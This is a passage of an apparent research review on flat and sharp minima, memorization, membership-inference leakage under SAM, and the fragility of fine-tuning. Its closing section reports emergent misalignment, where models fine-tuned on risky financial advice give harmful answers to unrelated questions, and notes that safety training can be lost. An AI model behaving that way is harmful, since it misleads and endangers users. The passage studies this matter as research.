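The edit also shows that directions that are flat for small steps can raise the loss when the weights move far along many of them at once. The researchers removed only the 7B model's flattest directions, but its perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase of about 0.18 in the average loss. This would put the edited model outside a basin with a cutoff of 0.1.

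### A check with exact curvature

K-FAC only approximates the Fisher matrix, so *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. One was a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of pure noise with random labels. Keeping only the sharpest directions in the first layer, about 45 of them, preserved nearly all of the accuracy on real images, but the network then gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the same label as in training. In the last layer, accuracy on real images and memory of the noise images did not separate in this way.

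When 10% of the real images had wrong labels, the sharpest directions across all layers combined favoured the true labels only if the curvature was computed from correctly labelled images alone. If the wrong labels were included, this held only in some individual layers. That requirement is a problem in practice, because someone looking for an unknown loophole doesn't have a clean dataset. The OLMo edit may have worked better because its sample of 20 million tokens probably contained few of the memorized passages.

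They also tested whether each memorized example has its own directions, by removing the sharpest directions for one image at a time. After they removed nine directions for a mislabelled image, the network still reproduced 99.8% of the wrong labels across all the mislabelled images. Doing the same for a noise image cut accuracy on the noise images to 75.6%. The wrong labels fit the idea well, but the noise images evidently share some of the directions that store them.

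A linear model gives an exact account of why removing memorized directions can help. Each input has $r$ informative numbers and $d$ random ones, which act as a barcode that identifies the example. With $n$ training examples and noisy labels, the fit uses chance correlations between the barcodes and the label noise. Deleting the barcode weights afterwards lowers the expected squared error on clean data by

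$$\text{noise variance} \times \frac{d}{n-r-d-1}$$

With 1,000 examples, 10 informative numbers and 400 barcode numbers, this is 0.68 times the noise variance. The formula assumes that we can tell the barcode from the useful inputs. If a weak but useful input gets mixed up with the barcode, the deletion loses real information, and it is best to delete nothing when few labels are wrong. The loss resembles what happened to arithmetic and rare facts in OLMo, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

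### Flatter training and privacy

If flat minima hold less information about individual examples, training for flatness should protect privacy. Kim, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023) using membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a given example was in the training set. They tested classifiers for images, shopping records and medical data, not language models. They compared SGD with SAM and with an optimizer they designed to find sharp minima.

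In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses "member" if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. Each cell gives the attack's accuracy (random guessing gets 50%), followed by the classifier's test accuracy.

| Data | Sharp-seeking | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 59.7% / 76.1% | 77.2% / 80.3% | 79.1% / 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.9% / 92.9% | 59.4% / 96.0% | 61.6% / 96.7% |
| Purchase-100 (shopping) | 61.0% / 84.3% | 66.8% / 85.5% | 67.3% / 85.5% |
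| Texas-100 (medical) | 59.9% / 50.0% | 65.2% / 50.8% | 66.6% / 51.3% |

Networks trained with SAM generalized as well as those trained with SGD or better, but they leaked more about which examples were in their training data. A stronger attack, which trains many comparison networks with and without each example, also showed more leakage under SAM. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified 8.8% of the CIFAR-10 training images under SGD and 12.5% under SAM.

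The sharp-seeking results are harder to interpret because that network probably hadn't fitted its training set completely, so its better privacy may come from learning less. If it had classified every CIFAR-100 training image correctly, an attacker could have reached about 62% accuracy just by guessing "member" whenever the network was right. None of the four threshold attacks exceeded 59.7%.

Kim and colleagues give two connected reasons why SAM leaks more. One is that it remembers more unusual but valid examples, such as a close-up of a tiger's head. They estimated how much more often a network gets each training image right when that image is in the training set than when it isn't. SAM raised this score mostly in the low and middle range, not at the top, where pure noise tends to sit. Its gains in test accuracy came mainly from atypical images that depend on a few similar training examples.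 (The SGD scores came from an earlier public release, so other differences in training could contribute.)

The other reason is that SAM makes the network less confident on new data. This has been proved for a linear model that fits its training data exactly, with a small sharpness penalty. The labels fix the model's outputs on training examples, but the penalty makes its outputs on new examples spread less widely around zero. Suppose that every training example has an output of 2 or −2, and that outputs on new examples follow a bell curve centered at zero. If the curve's standard deviation is 2, the model is at least as confident on about 32% of new examples as it is on training examples. If the penalty reduces the standard deviation to 1, that falls to about 5%, and the attacker mistakes far fewer new examples for training examples.

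So a flatter solution can hold more information about individual examples and generalize better because of it. This fits Becker and colleagues' finding that penalizing memory of individual images lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100. It's a problem for the simple hope that memorization is harmful and occurs in sharp minima.

### Narrow fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model on a small, specialised dataset, and later training can undo the change. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* examines this in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers fine-tuned it on mixtures of specialised and general text, then went back to general text alone and followed the loss $L$ on the specialised data. For an update $\delta$, the change in that loss is about

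$$\nabla L\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

The first term is the conflict between the two kinds of training, and the second is the effect of curvature. With a larger share of specialised text, the curvature term mattered more and the loss was sharper along the updates that undid the fine-tuning. Curvature can erase a behaviour even without a conflict. For example, if the first term is zero, the curvature along the update is 50 and the update has length 0.1, the loss still rises by 0.25.

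Here a narrow solution is sharp along at least one important direction. Training still reached it, and the sharpness only made the behaviour easy to lose once the training data changed. That is worrying if the behaviour is a safety measure.

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code or give risky financial advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model that gave bad advice only about money would also fit the financial training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards such a narrow solution by changing the learning rate schedule. Some of their schedules repeatedly raised the learning rate again, which might move a model out of one minimum and into another.

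*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compares 29 schedules for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions, but no schedule gave a meaningful advantage. The largest gap between such runs kept shrinking as they used more evaluation data, as one would expect if it were mostly sampling noise. In most of their other combinations of model and dataset, too, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

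This suggests that ordinary changes to the schedule don't easily lead to a narrow solution, but it offers little evidence about why. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure sharpness or volume, and they acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum.

Another of their results complicates any explanation based on the width of the two solutions. They fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions, using either the most downvoted or the most upvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some. Good chemistry answers don't teach harmful behavior, so part of the effect may be the loss of earlier safety training.
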